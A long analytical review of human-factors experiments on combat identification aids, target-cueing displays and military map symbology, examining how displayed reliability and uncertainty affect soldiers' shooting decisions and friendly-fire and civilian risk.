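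The label "60% reliable" is also easy to misunderstand, because it describes the share of friends the aid recognised. Two thirds of the targets were enemies, so a target had a 67% chance of being hostile before the soldier pressed the switch. Ten of the aid's 12 "unknown" answers per round were for enemies, so an "unknown" answer raised that chance to 83%.

Querying a target took 1.9 seconds on average, yet the soldiers fired their first shot at an enemy after about 3.3 seconds with an aid and 3.4 seconds without one. Kogler concludes that the aid's answer sped up the rest of the decision. That is plausible, but the targets vanished after three or four seconds, so the average could not have been much longer.

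### Telling people how reliable the aid is

Kogler told every soldier the aid's reliability, so the experiment cannot show whether telling them helped. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested this with 24 people in a simulated shooting task (*Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, 2009). Everyone used aids of differing reliability, but the researchers told only half the participants how reliable each aid was.

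The researchers needed a standard for how much reliance was appropriate. Mistakes alone do not prove over-reliance, because someone who follows a usually correct aid will still make mistakes when the aid is wrong. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a summary of the Canadian research project that included this work, explains that the researchers calculated the best response bias for the mix of targets and the scoring rules, then compared each person's actual bias with it.

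In signal detection theory, if p is the chance that an "unknown" is hostile, the best bias is

c = (1/d′) × ln[(1 − p)/p × cost of shooting a friend / cost of sparing an enemy].

d′ measures how well the shooter can tell friends from enemies by eye, and a negative c means the shooter is inclined to shoot. For the group of 50 enemies and 50 friends, the best c with no aid is 0 if the shooter has a d′ of 2 and the two kinds of error are equally bad. After an "unknown", the best c is −0.46 with a 60% transponder and −1.15 with a 90% one, because enemies make up a larger share of the unknowns. The next table shows the expected results if the shooter always spares people who reply.

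| Aid and bias | Friends shot | Enemies shot |
|---|---|---|
| No aid, c = 0 | 8 | 42 |
| 60% transponders, c still 0 | 3 | 42 |
| 60% transponders, best c for equal costs | 6 | 46 |
| 90% transponders, c still 0 | 1 | 42 |
| 90% transponders, best c for equal costs | 3 | 49 |
| 60% transponders, best c if shooting a friend is ten times as bad | 1 | 31 |

A shooter who becomes readier to fire after "unknown", as the equal-cost formula recommends, hits more enemies but also more friends. The additional friends hit equal more than half of those that the transponders would have saved with 60% transponders, and a little over a quarter with 90% transponders. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to hit a friend than to miss an enemy, which an experimenter sets with points and an army has to settle in its rules of engagement.

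Wang and colleagues found that people who were told the reliability adjusted their bias to it more appropriately than people who had to estimate it themselves, who had trouble doing so. This is good evidence that stating the reliability changes behaviour in the intended direction, although the study had just two groups of 12. It does not show that disclosure reduces wrongful shootings. A reliability figure that is the same for every "unknown" cannot show which ones are friends, so its direct effect is on bias.

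People who believed an aid was more reliable tended to trust it more, and people who trusted it more relied on it more, but the link between believed reliability and actual reliance was weak. In a further experiment that Bryant summarises, changing how people activated the aid and how it presented its answer affected their trust but generally not their reliance. Designers who ask soldiers whether they trust a display may therefore learn little about when those soldiers will shoot.

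### A pie chart and a mesh

A soldier can forget a spoken briefing, and an aid's reliability can change during a patrol. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011), in *Beyond Identity*, tested two kinds of display that kept the aid's reliability in view. A pie chart showed reliability as a share of a circle, and a random mesh pattern broke up and dimmed as reliability fell. They also compared integrated versions, in which the same graphic showed the aid's answer and its reliability, with separate versions, in which the two appeared apart.

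People relied on the aid more appropriately with the integrated versions and had higher sensitivity with the mesh than with the pie chart.

Showing the aid's answer and its reliability in one graphic probably helped because an "unknown" means little without its reliability. A hurried shooter can read the answer and skip a reliability figure shown separately, but a single graphic presents both at once. By the same reasoning, an operator could skip a percentage printed beside a box.

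The mesh may have worked because a broken, faint pattern looks unreliable at a glance. With a pie chart, people have to judge the size of a slice, which takes attention away from the target's uniform and weapon. That could explain why sensitivity rose even though both graphics showed the same reliability. If so, the gain came from what shooters saw for themselves, not from extra information from the aid, and it might shrink when the target is too far away to see well.

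A mesh can give a soldier a quick sense of "more" or "less", but the soldier cannot tell from it whether an "unknown" is hostile 71% or 91% of the time. The soldier could also take a faint mark to mean a weak threat.

### Positions that arrive late

An interrogator checks one person at a time. Blue-force tracking shows the reported positions of all equipped friends on a map, so a soldier can check whether any are reported where a figure has appeared. In a 2011 report, Bryant and Smith compared the two in a modified video game. Their 24 volunteers guarded a checkpoint with no aid, with a light on the rifle that turned blue when they queried a friend, or with a handheld map of blue dots.

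Both aids led people to shoot more enemies and fewer friends, which raised sensitivity. The two aids did not differ significantly. The rifle light never failed and there were no civilians, so a dark light always meant an enemy. The experiment therefore shows how such an aid performs in the best case, without the ambiguity that makes "unknown" dangerous.

In the next experiment, the dots on the map lagged ten seconds behind the friends' real positions. Someone walking covers about 14 metres in that time, so a friend could come into view at a spot where the map showed nobody. People still shot more than 90% of the enemies, but they shot significantly more friends. Warning them about the delay made no measurable difference. Their errors fell again when the map went back to real time, so practice or tiredness is an unlikely explanation for the increase.

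This result is evidence against relying on a warning to fix a misleading display. People knew from the warning that the dots were old but not where the friends had gone, so they may have had no practical way to correct for the lag. The warned round also always came second, so some people may already have noticed the lag before they were warned. Bryant and Smith note that real tracking systems typically lag by several minutes.

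They found a strong shift towards shooting and no significant change in sensitivity. This does not prove that people could still tell friends from enemies equally well. If someone shoots 95% of enemies throughout, but the share of friends they shoot rises from 5% to 20%, sensitivity (d′) falls from 3.3 to 2.5 and response bias (c) moves from 0 to −0.4. Shooting a larger share of friends but the same share of enemies implies some loss of sensitivity, which an experiment with two dozen people can easily miss.

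### Borrowed uniforms and expected attacks

Friends can also be hard to recognise because of how they look. In Bryant and Smith's 2009 experiment without an aid, some figures had a feature of the other side, and the volunteers shot between 15% and 25% of the friends. That share did not differ reliably between rounds, although Bryant's earlier project summary had reported that it rose when friends had an enemy feature.

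Bryant and Smith's formula and hit rates contradict their conclusion that people shot more readily when some enemies resembled friends and less readily when some friends resembled enemies. People shot fewer enemies when two in ten enemies wore the friendly uniform or carried the friendly rifle, and they shot the most enemies when two in ten friends walked towards them, as enemies normally did. People may not have been more cautious overall when hits dropped, because sparing only the disguised enemies would produce the same drop. A working transponder would help a friend in an unfamiliar uniform, but not a civilian carrying a rifle.

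Expectations affect shooting too. Bryant describes an experiment in which 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and judged whether each figure was friendly, neutral or hostile. After a briefing that warned of a general threat, they reported more hostile figures. They also mistook friends and neutrals for enemies more often, though that difference was marginal. Bryant and Smith used a threat briefing in the 2011 experiments because people in their pilot studies had been too afraid of shooting friends. They told the volunteers that the enemy was about to attack an orphanage. The number of friends shot in these simulations therefore depends partly on the briefing.

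### What prevents a wrongful shooting

Increasing sensitivity is the better way to protect friends because it does not require letting more enemies go. Kogler's perfect aid increased sensitivity by identifying every friend. But a transponder protects only people whose transponder works. Everyone else depends on the shooter's eyesight and willingness to hold fire, so a display that makes soldiers readier to shoot at an "unknown" puts those people at greater risk. A cautious bias can prevent more wrongful shootings of these people than an accurate reliability figure can, but it also lets more enemies go.

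When no transponder answers, a display could show "No reply", which is more accurate than a red light or a word such as "hostile". Leaving out the reliability figure would be safer where few friends carry transponders or many civilians are present, because a soldier might read "90%" as the chance that the target is an enemy.

The shooting experiments were small, and most took place on computers. Kogler tested 12 people, Wang and colleagues 24, and Bryant and Smith at most 30 per experiment. Kogler's soldiers used real rifles, but their targets did not shoot back. In Kogler's experiment and both of Bryant and Smith's reports, every target was either a friend or an enemy. This left out civilians, whose presence makes an "unknown" from the aid least informative.

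The researchers also knew each aid's exact reliability because they had programmed it. A platoon could estimate part of that figure by testing every helmet set before a patrol. If 27 of 30 replied, r would be 90% for that platoon at that moment. The test would not cover the allied unit in the next valley, a battery that failed an hour later, or the number of civilians on the road, all of which affect the chance that an "unknown" is hostile.

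## Experiments with highlighted targets and threat overlays

A transponder provides information about one person the soldier is already aiming at, whereas software that marks suspected targets on an image also affects where the operator looks. A wrong mark can therefore do harm even if the operator doesn't believe it, because looking at it takes time the operator needed for another part of the scene.

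### Boxes on radar images

The U.S. Air Force tested such marks on radar images of a real Scud missile launcher, which stood at three sites in Florida near a communications van and a truck that resembled the launcher. In *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar*, See, Davis and Kuperman (1997) asked 12 volunteers from an Air Force base to click on the launcher and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. None of the volunteers had worked with radar operationally, though nine had taken part in similar experiments. They saw 180 images, all containing the launcher, once with four white boxes on each image and once without.

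| Boxes on the image | Launcher found | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 4.1 |
| Four, none of them on a vehicle | 71% | 3.9 |
| Four, on the launcher, the truck and two patches of clutter | 80% | 4.7 |
| Four, on all three vehicles and one patch of clutter | 88% | 4.7 |

Overall, people found the launcher 79% of the time and took about five and a half seconds, with or without boxes. The boxes only raised their confidence, from 4.1 to 4.4. At the hardest site, among scattered pines, confidence rose from 3.1 to 3.8 while accuracy stayed just above 60%. See and colleagues count this as a benefit because they prefer a confident operator to an equally accurate one who has no faith in the decision. That seems wrong for targeting, because someone who is right 62% of the time should feel unsure, and a box that makes them more confident gives them less reason to ask for another image.

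They also conclude that showing only false boxes is worse than showing none. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the 71% comes from the 60 images on which the software boxed no vehicle, while the 79% comes from all 180. At two of the sites, the images in that group of 60 may have been harder. At the third, an open field, people found the launcher in every image where all four boxes were false, but in only 86% of those where all three vehicles had boxes. Accuracy over each site's full set of images hardly differed with and without boxes, so the boxes may have had no effect on accuracy.

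The effect on confidence is harder to dismiss. Among the pines, people found the launcher 51% of the time with no boxes and 53% of the time with boxes on both the launcher and the truck, but their confidence was 2.5 without the boxes and 4.3 with them. The boxes made people more confident that they were looking in the right place but didn't help them choose between the two similar vehicles.

The software scored every region by how strongly it stood out from its surroundings and boxed the top four, but all four boxes looked the same. Displaying the scores might have alerted people when all four detections were weak, but it would not have shown whether a detection was a launcher or a truck.

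Entin, Entin and Serfaty (1996, summarised by See and colleagues) tested richer displays. People looked for targets among distorted silhouettes, and the software put a black square on each object it took for a target. Depending on the version, they could then call up the closest match from a list of target types, the closest match with a confidence rating, or the three closest matches in order. People did better with every version than they did unaided. The list of three was the best version when the software wrongly marked 10% of the non-targets and the worst when it wrongly marked 40%, perhaps because it offered three military names for each harmless object the software marked.

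Most participants said they would want the single match with a confidence rating when time was short, but this preference does not show that the rating improved their decisions. In a 1997 follow-up, people using that version were more accurate than without help but took about 25% longer, possibly because they had to ask for the extra information.

In a pilot experiment by MacMillan and the same three researchers, people marked more non-targets as targets when they expected many enemies (Entin, Entin and colleagues, 1995, *Situation awareness and human performance in target recognition*). Some of that shift is reasonable if enemies really are common.

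### False marks and missing marks

*Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018) compared two ways software can fail, by marking the wrong things or by leaving real targets unmarked. The 140 participants, students and online workers, clicked on tanks in pictures of grassland while a tank icon floated above suspected targets. One group saw some tanks without icons, while the other saw icons above every tank but also above some houses. The share of correct cases ranged from 25% to 100%.

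Even a few false icons made people worse at finding tanks than they were with no icons at all, and the effect was greatest for distant tanks. Missing icons never had this effect. People in the false-icon group were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as people in the missing-icon group, and twice as likely to click on something that was not a tank. They spent less time on each picture as the number of false icons grew, whereas people with missing icons searched for longer.

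Every tank the false-icon group missed had an icon, so anyone who clicked on every icon would have found them all. Participants must have dismissed some correct icons or stopped before reaching them. Monfort and colleagues think the participants gave up.

But the design probably exaggerates the difference. At the 25% level, the missing-icon group had 36 tanks to find, while the other group had nine tanks and 27 houses with icons. The low-prevalence effect would lead the second group to miss a larger share of tanks even without icons.

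Trust hardly differed between the groups despite the large difference in performance, so here too a developer would have learned little by asking about trust.

Whether false alerts or missed enemies harm a gunner's performance more may depend on the person. In *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, Chen and Terrence (2008) had 24 students act as a tank gunner while also running a ground robot and answering questions over a headset. A vibrating belt and a red dot on a small diagram indicated the direction of suspected enemies. For half the students, the system signalled all ten enemies but also gave eight false alerts. For the other half, it gave no false alerts but signalled only two of the ten enemies.

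Chen and Terrence describe both versions as 60% reliable because each was right in 12 of 20 cases. But in the first version, alerts were correct 56% of the time and silences were always correct. In the second, alerts were always correct and silences were correct 56% of the time. A gunner who read "60%" on the display would have trusted the first version's silences and the second version's alerts far too little.

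Students who rated themselves good at controlling their attention found more enemies with the version that missed targets, and the rest did better with the version prone to false alerts. The first group apparently searched on their own when there were few alerts, while the others waited for an alert. Each version had 12 students, divided again by their questionnaire answers, so the result is better treated as a reason for further study than as a basis for design. It may help explain why other experiments disagree about which error is worse.

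The most favorable evidence for marking targets comes from *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* (Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson, 2017), in which 28 soldiers searched an immersive virtual environment for human figures and identified them as friendly or hostile. Imperfect marks helped the soldiers detect figures, especially at night. The soldiers also told friend from enemy better among marked figures than among unmarked ones.

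The researchers varied whether the software was more likely to detect enemies, friends or neither. The marks looked the same on everyone, but a bias toward one side made them evidence of allegiance. Suppose the software marks 90% of enemies and 60% of friends in a crowd with equal numbers of each. A marked person then has a 60% chance of being an enemy, and an unmarked person a 20% chance. The soldiers changed how readily they called a marked figure hostile. The change was in the right direction but too small, a common pattern that psychologists call "sluggish beta". A confidence score for "person" would not show such a bias in the software. Reiner and colleagues suggest telling operators about it when the developer knows of it.

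### What people overlook beside a mark

People who concentrate on what a display has marked may overlook everything else, an effect called attentional tunnelling. Radiologists using software that marks suspicious spots sometimes stop searching too early, especially when disease is rare, according to research reviewed in *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (Gardony, Okano and colleagues, 2022).

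In an earlier experiment, in 2007, Chen and Terrence gave gunners perfectly reliable cues to the direction of enemies but none to the direction of civilians, whom the gunners also had to report. With the cues, the gunners found more enemies and did better with the robot, but they reported fewer civilians. Chen and Terrence attribute this to the gunners spending less time looking at the rest of the scene, because the cues made it efficient to glance at the gunner's screen, deal with the enemy and return to the robot.

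That display would have seemed successful in an experiment that counted only enemies found. In the 2008 experiment, gunners reported 36% of the civilians when using the version prone to false alerts and 49% when using the version prone to misses. The difference was clear only among gunners who rated their own attention highly.

Marks that vary with the software's confidence might reduce tunnelling. Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe reported in 2017 that graded marks can work better than yes-or-no marks in search tasks modelled on computer-aided detection, and Gardony, Okano and colleagues cite their work as evidence that graded marks reduce tunnelling. One plausible reason is that a faint mark keeps the operator considering a doubtful spot, while a display with only full marks suggests that everything else is empty. But graded marks can't help operators notice objects the software did not detect,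 or civilians if its designers built it to look only for enemies.

### Detections that never reach the screen

Tunnelling makes the choice of display threshold more important, because people search less carefully where there is no mark. Developers have a good reason to set the threshold high, since too many false marks can cancel the benefit of marking. See and colleagues describe a 1986 study in which people found 67% of targets on radar images without marks, 90% when the marks included one false mark per image, and 67% when they included three. Participants in a 1980 study complained that more than four false marks were distracting, but they also found it disconcerting to have too few.

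*Aided Targeting System Simulation Evaluation* (De Maio and Becker, 1994) measured the drawbacks of a high threshold. In a simulator, twelve Apache helicopter crew members rose from behind cover, scanned an area for vehicles and sent a list of targets. They worked either by hand or with software that used a thermal camera, alone or combined with radar. Automatic scanning cut their time exposed from 258 seconds to between 37 and 61 seconds.

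The area contained 14 real targets. At the high threshold, the thermal version reported an average of 8.4 of them per scan, along with 3.6 false ones. At the low threshold, it reported 12.6 real targets and 19.8 false ones. Lowering the threshold thus gave the crew about four more real targets and 16 more false ones per scan, and reduced the chance that a detection was real from 70% to 39%.

The display also limited what the crew could easily see. It showed the 18 highest-ranked detections as small pictures, six at a time, and the crew had to step through frames of the full scan to see the rest, which at the low threshold meant about 14 of the 32 detections. Finding a target that the software had missed required the same slow stepping, so people checked only a small area around the main group of vehicles. In the sample scans that De Maio and Becker print, people viewed 48 to just over 100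 square degrees with the software and 150 to more than 400 when searching by hand.

Viewing conditions were excellent, and the crew members missed only 42 of 3,095 targets. But more than half of the targets they missed while using the software had never appeared on their screens. With the low threshold, this happened less often but the job took longer. Misreading a confidence score can't explain these misses, because there was no score to read.

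Choosing what to leave off the screen is therefore as much a part of displaying confidence as choosing between a number and a colour. If a designer hides detections below 0.75, the operator cannot tell a detection scored 0.74 from no detection at all. Showing a count, such as "14 more detections", and outlining the parts of the scene that nobody has viewed would at least show the operator that something has been left out. Monfort and colleagues suggest that if software cannot mark distant targets reliably, it might mark only near ones while the operator searches the distance. That could work for a crew with time to search, provided somebody tells them that the software isn't marking distant targets.

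### Box, label, glow or graded mark

The three tanks from the earlier example, which scored 0.99, 0.80 and 0.74, would look quite different under the main designs.

| Display | Tank at 0.99 | Tank at 0.80 | Half-hidden tank at 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box, threshold 0.75 | Box | Identical box | Nothing |
| Box and label, threshold 0.75 | Box, "tank 0.99" | Box, "tank 0.80" | Nothing |
| Amber and red boxes, thresholds 0.75 and 0.90 | Red box | Amber box | Nothing |
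| Soft highlight, no threshold | Bright glow | Dimmer glow | Slightly dimmer glow |

Only the last design shows that 0.80 and 0.74 are similar scores. A mark can also vary in size. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, the software drew a larger symbol on a mammogram when it rated cancer as more likely. On a weapon sight, though, size already suggests how far away a target is.

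In the DSIAC Journal, Larkin and colleagues at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory recommended a soft highlight, in which the target itself would glow, with no box around it. Every person the software detects would glow faintly, and more brightly as the probability of a threat rose. They argued against a separate percentage because people can take in several shades of one colour at once. They suggested yellow as a starting point, since soldiers could confuse red with the aiming mark and green with foliage.

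Under these recommendations, brightness can represent the type of target, the software's certainty or the target's priority. A soldier who sees someone glow brightly therefore cannot know whether the software is sure that this is a person, sure that the person is hostile, or only ranking a possible threat first. The design is also supported mostly by theory and by studies of people searching still images. Larkin and colleagues themselves call for trials that include unmarked targets, wrong marks and people who conceal or draw weapons.

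Gardony, Okano and colleagues tested a soft highlight with soldiers in virtual reality. A figure in camouflage walked towards each soldier, who had to decide whether it was friendly or hostile while watching nearby windows for a civilian. The figure had a yellow box, a yellow glow or no mark, and the software wrongly marked about a third of the civilians in the street. The analysis covered 40 active-duty men.

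Neither mark made the soldiers notice the figure sooner or judge it more accurately. This is unsurprising, since the figure always came from one of four places and the marks didn't show which side it was on. When the figure was marked with a box, the soldiers let it come slightly closer before deciding, to 25 metres instead of about 27 or 28.

The soldiers found the glow more frustrating than having no mark, and they looked less at the marked figure and more at the surroundings. Several complained of eye discomfort, perhaps because the glow's grainy texture, which the researchers had added to imitate current headsets, seemed to flicker as the figure moved. Smoother graphics might fix that, but the result suggests that a highlight that works on a photograph may not work on someone walking.

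The experiment found little sign of attentional tunnelling, but it was not a hard test. The civilian appeared in most trials, in one of four windows, and kept moving, so soldiers reported the civilian 87.5% of the time. With the glow, they reported 81% of the civilians who appeared while they were looking at the figure and 90% of those who appeared at a set time, which hints at some tunnelling that a busier scene might reveal. The brightness of the glow did not indicate confidence, so the experiment tested the look of the Army's proposal without the part meant to help people judge.

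### A threat bar and a row of dots

In their 2024 experiment, Gardony and colleagues kept the box and put an uncertain estimate of allegiance above it. Thirty-six active-duty soldiers took part. The researchers excluded four for discomfort, very poor performance or incomplete data, and three because eye tracking suggested they were drowsy, which left 29 for the analysis.

The figure now appeared 75 or 50 metres away. Its camouflage was purely friendly, purely enemy, or a blend in which one side's pattern made up 65% or 51%. In one block of trials, the soldiers saw only the box. In another, a bar above the box filled as the estimate moved from "100% friendly" to "100% enemy". In the third, a row of ten dots filled in steps, so an estimate of 75% filled eight dots.

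The estimate changed ten times a second. The display used a hypothetical outcome plot, which conveys uncertainty by showing one possible value after another, so the estimate moves more when the system is less certain. The simulated software became more accurate and steadier as the figure approached. The soldiers took 3.3 seconds on average to decide, long enough for about 33 values to appear.

Gardony and colleagues expected both displays to improve accuracy and the dots, which people can count, to work best. They found little evidence of either. The soldiers' error rate was about 27% with pure camouflage, 30% with the 65% blend and 48% with the 51% blend, which is close to guessing. Time pressure probably mattered more than any display. In the 2022 version, where people took nearly 16 seconds, the error rate for pure camouflage was less than 7%.

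The displays seemed to change which mistakes people made about figures in pure camouflage. The table gives estimates of how often each answer was wrong.

| Starting distance and display | "Enemy" answers that were wrong | "Friendly" answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m, box only | 10% | 34% |
| 50 m, bar | 10% | 27% |
| 50 m, dots | 5% | 28% |
| 75 m, box only | 18% | 38% |
| 75 m, bar | 39% | 39% |
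| 75 m, dots | 33% | 37% |

At 50 metres, soldiers mistook friends for enemies much less often than they mistook enemies for friends, whichever display they had. They apparently called someone an enemy only when fairly sure. At 75 metres, they showed the same caution with only a box, but not with the bar or the dots.

The researchers interpret this as greater trust in the software when the target is hard to see. They may be right, but the practical result looks bad, because "enemy" answers about distant figures became roughly twice as likely to be wrong while "friendly" answers became no more reliable.

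If friends and enemies were equally common, as they were in 2022, a rough calculation from the table implies that soldiers mistook about 10% of the distant friends for enemies with the box alone, 39% with the bar and 29% with the dots. They would have recognised 45%, 61% and 58% of the enemies, respectively. Sensitivity (d′) would have fallen from about 1.2 with the box alone to 0.6 with the bar and 0.8 with the dots, so the soldiers would have become worse at telling the sides apart as well as readier to say "enemy".

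These results are tentative. If the blocks had 24 trials, as in 2022, each soldier judged only four distant figures in pure camouflage with each display. Even the finding that soldiers were cautious with the box alone is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the difference between "enemy" and "friendly" answers runs from −0.36 to 0.01, which just includes zero. The published table compares these answers under each display but does not directly compare the displays.

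The table also contains an evident misprint. For "enemy" answers about distant figures with the bar, it gives an estimate of 0.39, which lies outside the 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.22. The interval is probably the mistake, because the table also gives a difference of 0.00 between "enemy" and "friendly" answers, which fits two estimates of 0.39. If the estimate were wrong instead, the bar would not have removed the soldiers' caution, and the case would depend on the results for the dots.

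Gardony and colleagues attribute the caution to military training in avoiding friendly fire. That explanation seems incomplete, because the soldiers did not show this caution when the camouflage was blended, which is when a fear of shooting friends ought to matter most. With the 65% blend, they answered "enemy" slightly more often than "friendly".

The experiment cannot show whether displaying uncertainty helped or hurt, because the box alone gave no estimate of allegiance. The soldiers may have reacted to the estimate itself, "probably an enemy", and ignored the flicker meant to show how unsure the software was. Separating these effects would require another group that saw the same estimates on a steady bar, and perhaps one that saw a plain "friend" or "enemy" label. It would also help to know how often the estimate pointed to the correct side at each distance, which the paper does not report.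 The soldiers seem to have relied on the software most when the figure was far away, which is when it was least accurate.

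## Map symbols for uncertain identity and position

Air defence crews and headquarters staff usually see a contact only as a small coloured symbol on a map, whereas the soldiers who judged camouflaged figures under a threat bar could look at the figures themselves. The crews and staff therefore learn that a contact's identity, position or both are uncertain only if the symbol, or something beside it, shows this.

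### Seven labels for identity

The current American standard for these symbols is MIL-STD-2525E, the Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2022). Software companies supply the symbols for their maps, as in Esri's *Joint Military Symbology MIL-STD-2525E* (2025). NATO's counterpart is APP-6, now in Edition E (NATO, 2023). The details below come from the previous American edition, the Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2014), which took its definitions of identity from a NATO agreement.

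| Identity | Meaning | Colour | Frame for a ship | Outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pending | Nobody has yet tried to identify it | Yellow | Clover | Dotted |
| Unknown | Evaluated but not identified | Yellow | Clover | Solid |
| Assumed friend | Assumed friendly from its characteristics, behaviour or origin | Cyan | Circle | Dotted |
| Friend | Belongs to a friendly nation or group | Cyan | Circle | Solid |
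| Neutral | Neither supports nor opposes friendly forces | Green | Square | Solid |
| Suspect | Potentially hostile | Red | Diamond | Dotted |
| Hostile | Characteristics, behaviour or origin indicate a threat | Red | Diamond | Solid |

Shape repeats the information in the colour because the symbols must also work on a single-colour screen or when someone draws them by hand. This requirement is hard to meet if a scheme shows uncertainty only by fading or blurring, because people can't draw a partly transparent symbol with a marker pen.

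Friend and hostile each have a doubtful version, but neutral has none. The operator must label a probable fishing boat either "neutral", which overstates the evidence, or "unknown", which groups it with contacts that nobody can identify. Civilian contacts may have a purple fill unless they are labelled suspect or hostile. The fill is therefore missing when an operator is most likely to consider shooting, although the icon inside the frame can still show an airliner or a merchant ship.

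Under the standard, the label "hostile" does not necessarily mean clearance to engage. A separate bar above the symbol marks a hostile contact as a target (red), a non-target (white) or expired (orange).

A dashed outline means that a position is planned, anticipated or suspected, while a black-and-white dotted outline means that the identity is in doubt. One outline cannot show both, so the standard drops the position marking for suspect, assumed friend and pending contacts. If the position of such a contact is also in doubt, the outline does not show it.

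### A contact that drifts from 45% to 55%

Software that combines sensor reports may rate a target as 40% hostile and 60% friendly, an example from *Uncertainties in complex dynamic environments* (Atoyan, Robert and Duquet, 2011). The definitions in the table contain no percentages, so whoever connects such software to a map has to choose thresholds.

Suppose a ship is either hostile or neutral, and the probability that it is hostile rises from 45% to 55% over ten minutes. One possible rule is to show the more likely identity. A more cautious rule is to show "unknown" below 50%, "suspect" from 50% to 80% and "hostile" above 80%.

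| Hostile probability | Symbol for the likelier identity | Symbol under the cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | Green square | Yellow clover |
| 49% | Green square | Yellow clover |
| 51% | Solid red diamond | Dotted red diamond |
| 55% | Solid red diamond | Dotted red diamond |

The symbol's colour and shape both change between 49% and 51%, a difference that someone reading the percentages would hardly notice. The size of the visual change has little to do with the strength of the evidence. Evidence only 1.5 times as likely from a hostile ship as from a neutral one is enough to raise the probability from 45% to 55% and change the symbol. Further evidence, three times as likely from a hostile ship, would raise the probability from 55% to 79%, but under the cautious rule the symbol would stay the same.

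If the estimate hovers around 50%, the symbol will keep flipping between yellow and red. Programmers can prevent this by turning the symbol red at 55% and back to yellow only at 45%. But a ship at 50% will then be yellow if its probability has been rising and red if it has been falling, so two ships with identical evidence can look different.

The labels also don't show what kind of doubt there is. A ship may be "unknown" because there is no evidence about it or because good evidence conflicts. Missing evidence calls for a closer look, while conflicting evidence may mean that a sensor is faulty or that the software has attached a report to the wrong ship. "Suspect" doesn't show why an aircraft is suspected or what else it might be, such as a friendly fighter or an airliner. The standard has a term, "zombie", for a suspect aircraft that conforms to air traffic control rules or follows a recognised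 traffic pattern, so an aircraft can behave much like an airliner and still be marked with a red diamond.

The labels are still worth keeping because everyone who receives the track has the same definition of "suspect", and a commander can attach rules to it. An uncalibrated "55%" has neither advantage, so displays should show extra information about uncertainty beside the label, not in place of it.

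The standard already has a field that could hold some of this uncertainty. An evaluation rating consists of a letter for the reliability of the source, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and a digit for the credibility of the information, from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F means that reliability cannot be judged, and 6 means the same for credibility. An F6 rating therefore shows that the operator has no basis for an opinion about the contact, which a single percentage cannot express. But the scale has no rule for turning a classifier's score into a grade. If a programmer rated every score above 0.8 as "probably true", the ratings would have the same calibration problem as the scores.

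### How easily people find a doubtful symbol

Small changes to a symbol's outline can decide whether people find a contact at all. *Detection of Common Warfighting Symbology (MIL-STD-2525) Air Symbols* (Fletcher, Arnold and Cockshell, 2011) reports an experiment in which 23 employees of Australia's defence research organisation searched for one identity among 10 or 40 aircraft symbols. In the edition of the standard that Australian projects then required, only a small question mark beside the frame distinguished suspect from hostile and assumed friend from friend.

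Each additional symbol on the screen added about 12 milliseconds to a search for an unknown or neutral aircraft, and about 25 milliseconds on average to a search for one of the other four identities. When symbols half covered one another, people missed those four about 15% of the time. Hostile aircraft took longer to find than suspect ones, probably because the suspect symbol has a question mark, which is easier to spot than its absence.

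The next edition replaced the question mark with dashes of white and the identity's colour, which cut the search time to about 10 milliseconds per symbol for hostile aircraft and about 15 for suspect ones. But friends and assumed friends became harder to find, and participants complained that white hardly stood out from cyan. The 2014 edition uses black-and-white dots instead, which should have better contrast, but the Australian results don't cover them.

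Participants searched a plain black screen without a map, speed lines or track numbers, so Fletcher and colleagues reasonably regard their results as close to a best case.

### Faded and blended icons

Other researchers have made the icon itself less distinct as certainty falls. Finger and Bisantz (2002), in *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task*, tested icons for radar contacts that might be hostile or friendly. Some icons were degraded, and others blended the two identities. People could sort and rank five sets of these icons by certainty.

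The researchers then used three of the sets on a simulated radar screen. Participants saw degraded icons, ordinary icons with printed probabilities, or degraded icons with printed probabilities, and had to decide whether contacts were hostile or friendly. People with only the degraded icons did better than the others on some measures and equally well on the rest.

Adding numbers to the degraded icons therefore did not help. The icon and the number came from the same estimate, so the number added precision but no evidence, and it gave people more to read. The result supports graphics as an alternative to percentages, but deciding about a contact is a different task from noticing a faint one.

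Bisantz and colleagues (2005), in *Displaying uncertainty*, compared more formats in a simulated share-buying task. They showed the chance that a share would be profitable as blurred and coloured icons, phrases, numbers or combinations of these. The format made little difference, but people did better when the scale had finer steps.

In another experiment, people rated how well different probabilities fitted a given icon, phrase or number. Someone might say, for example, that 75% fits "likely" perfectly, 60% fits somewhat and 30% does not fit. The answers were very similar across people and formats, so a blurred icon need not be vaguer than a phrase.

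Finer steps helped these buyers more than extra grades helped people responding to alarms. This may be because small differences matter when someone compares several options, whereas a person answering an alarm may only need to know whether to act. If so, finer steps should help an operator choose which of ten contacts to investigate first. This does not require a different colour for every step.

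### A missile, a bird or a plane

*Comparing Uncertainty Visualizations for a Dynamic Decision-Making Task* (Bisantz, Cao and colleagues, 2011) describes the closest of these experiments to air defence, a game in which people decided whether to destroy moving objects before they reached a city. The objects were missiles, birds or planes. One display showed each object's most likely type as a solid icon. A second varied that icon's transparency with the uncertainty, and a third used transparency to show the probability that the object was a missile. A fourth let people switch among the three.

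If an object is either a missile or a bird, and the probability that it is a missile rises from 45% to 55%, the first display changes from a solid bird to a solid missile at 50%. The second changes from a faint bird to a faint missile. The third could show a missile icon throughout, with its opacity rising gradually from 45% to 55%.

People performed best when they could switch among the three displays, and printing the probability beside the icon had little effect. The displays are useful for different questions, such as what an object most likely is or how likely it is to be a missile, which may be why access to all three helped. However, a busy crew may not have a free hand or the attention to switch.

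People who could see the probabilities, as graphics or numbers, also fired earlier, when objects were farther from the city and less likely to be missiles. Firing early may be sensible when waiting could mean losing the city. But if the estimates were sound, a larger share of the objects these people fired at would have been birds and planes.

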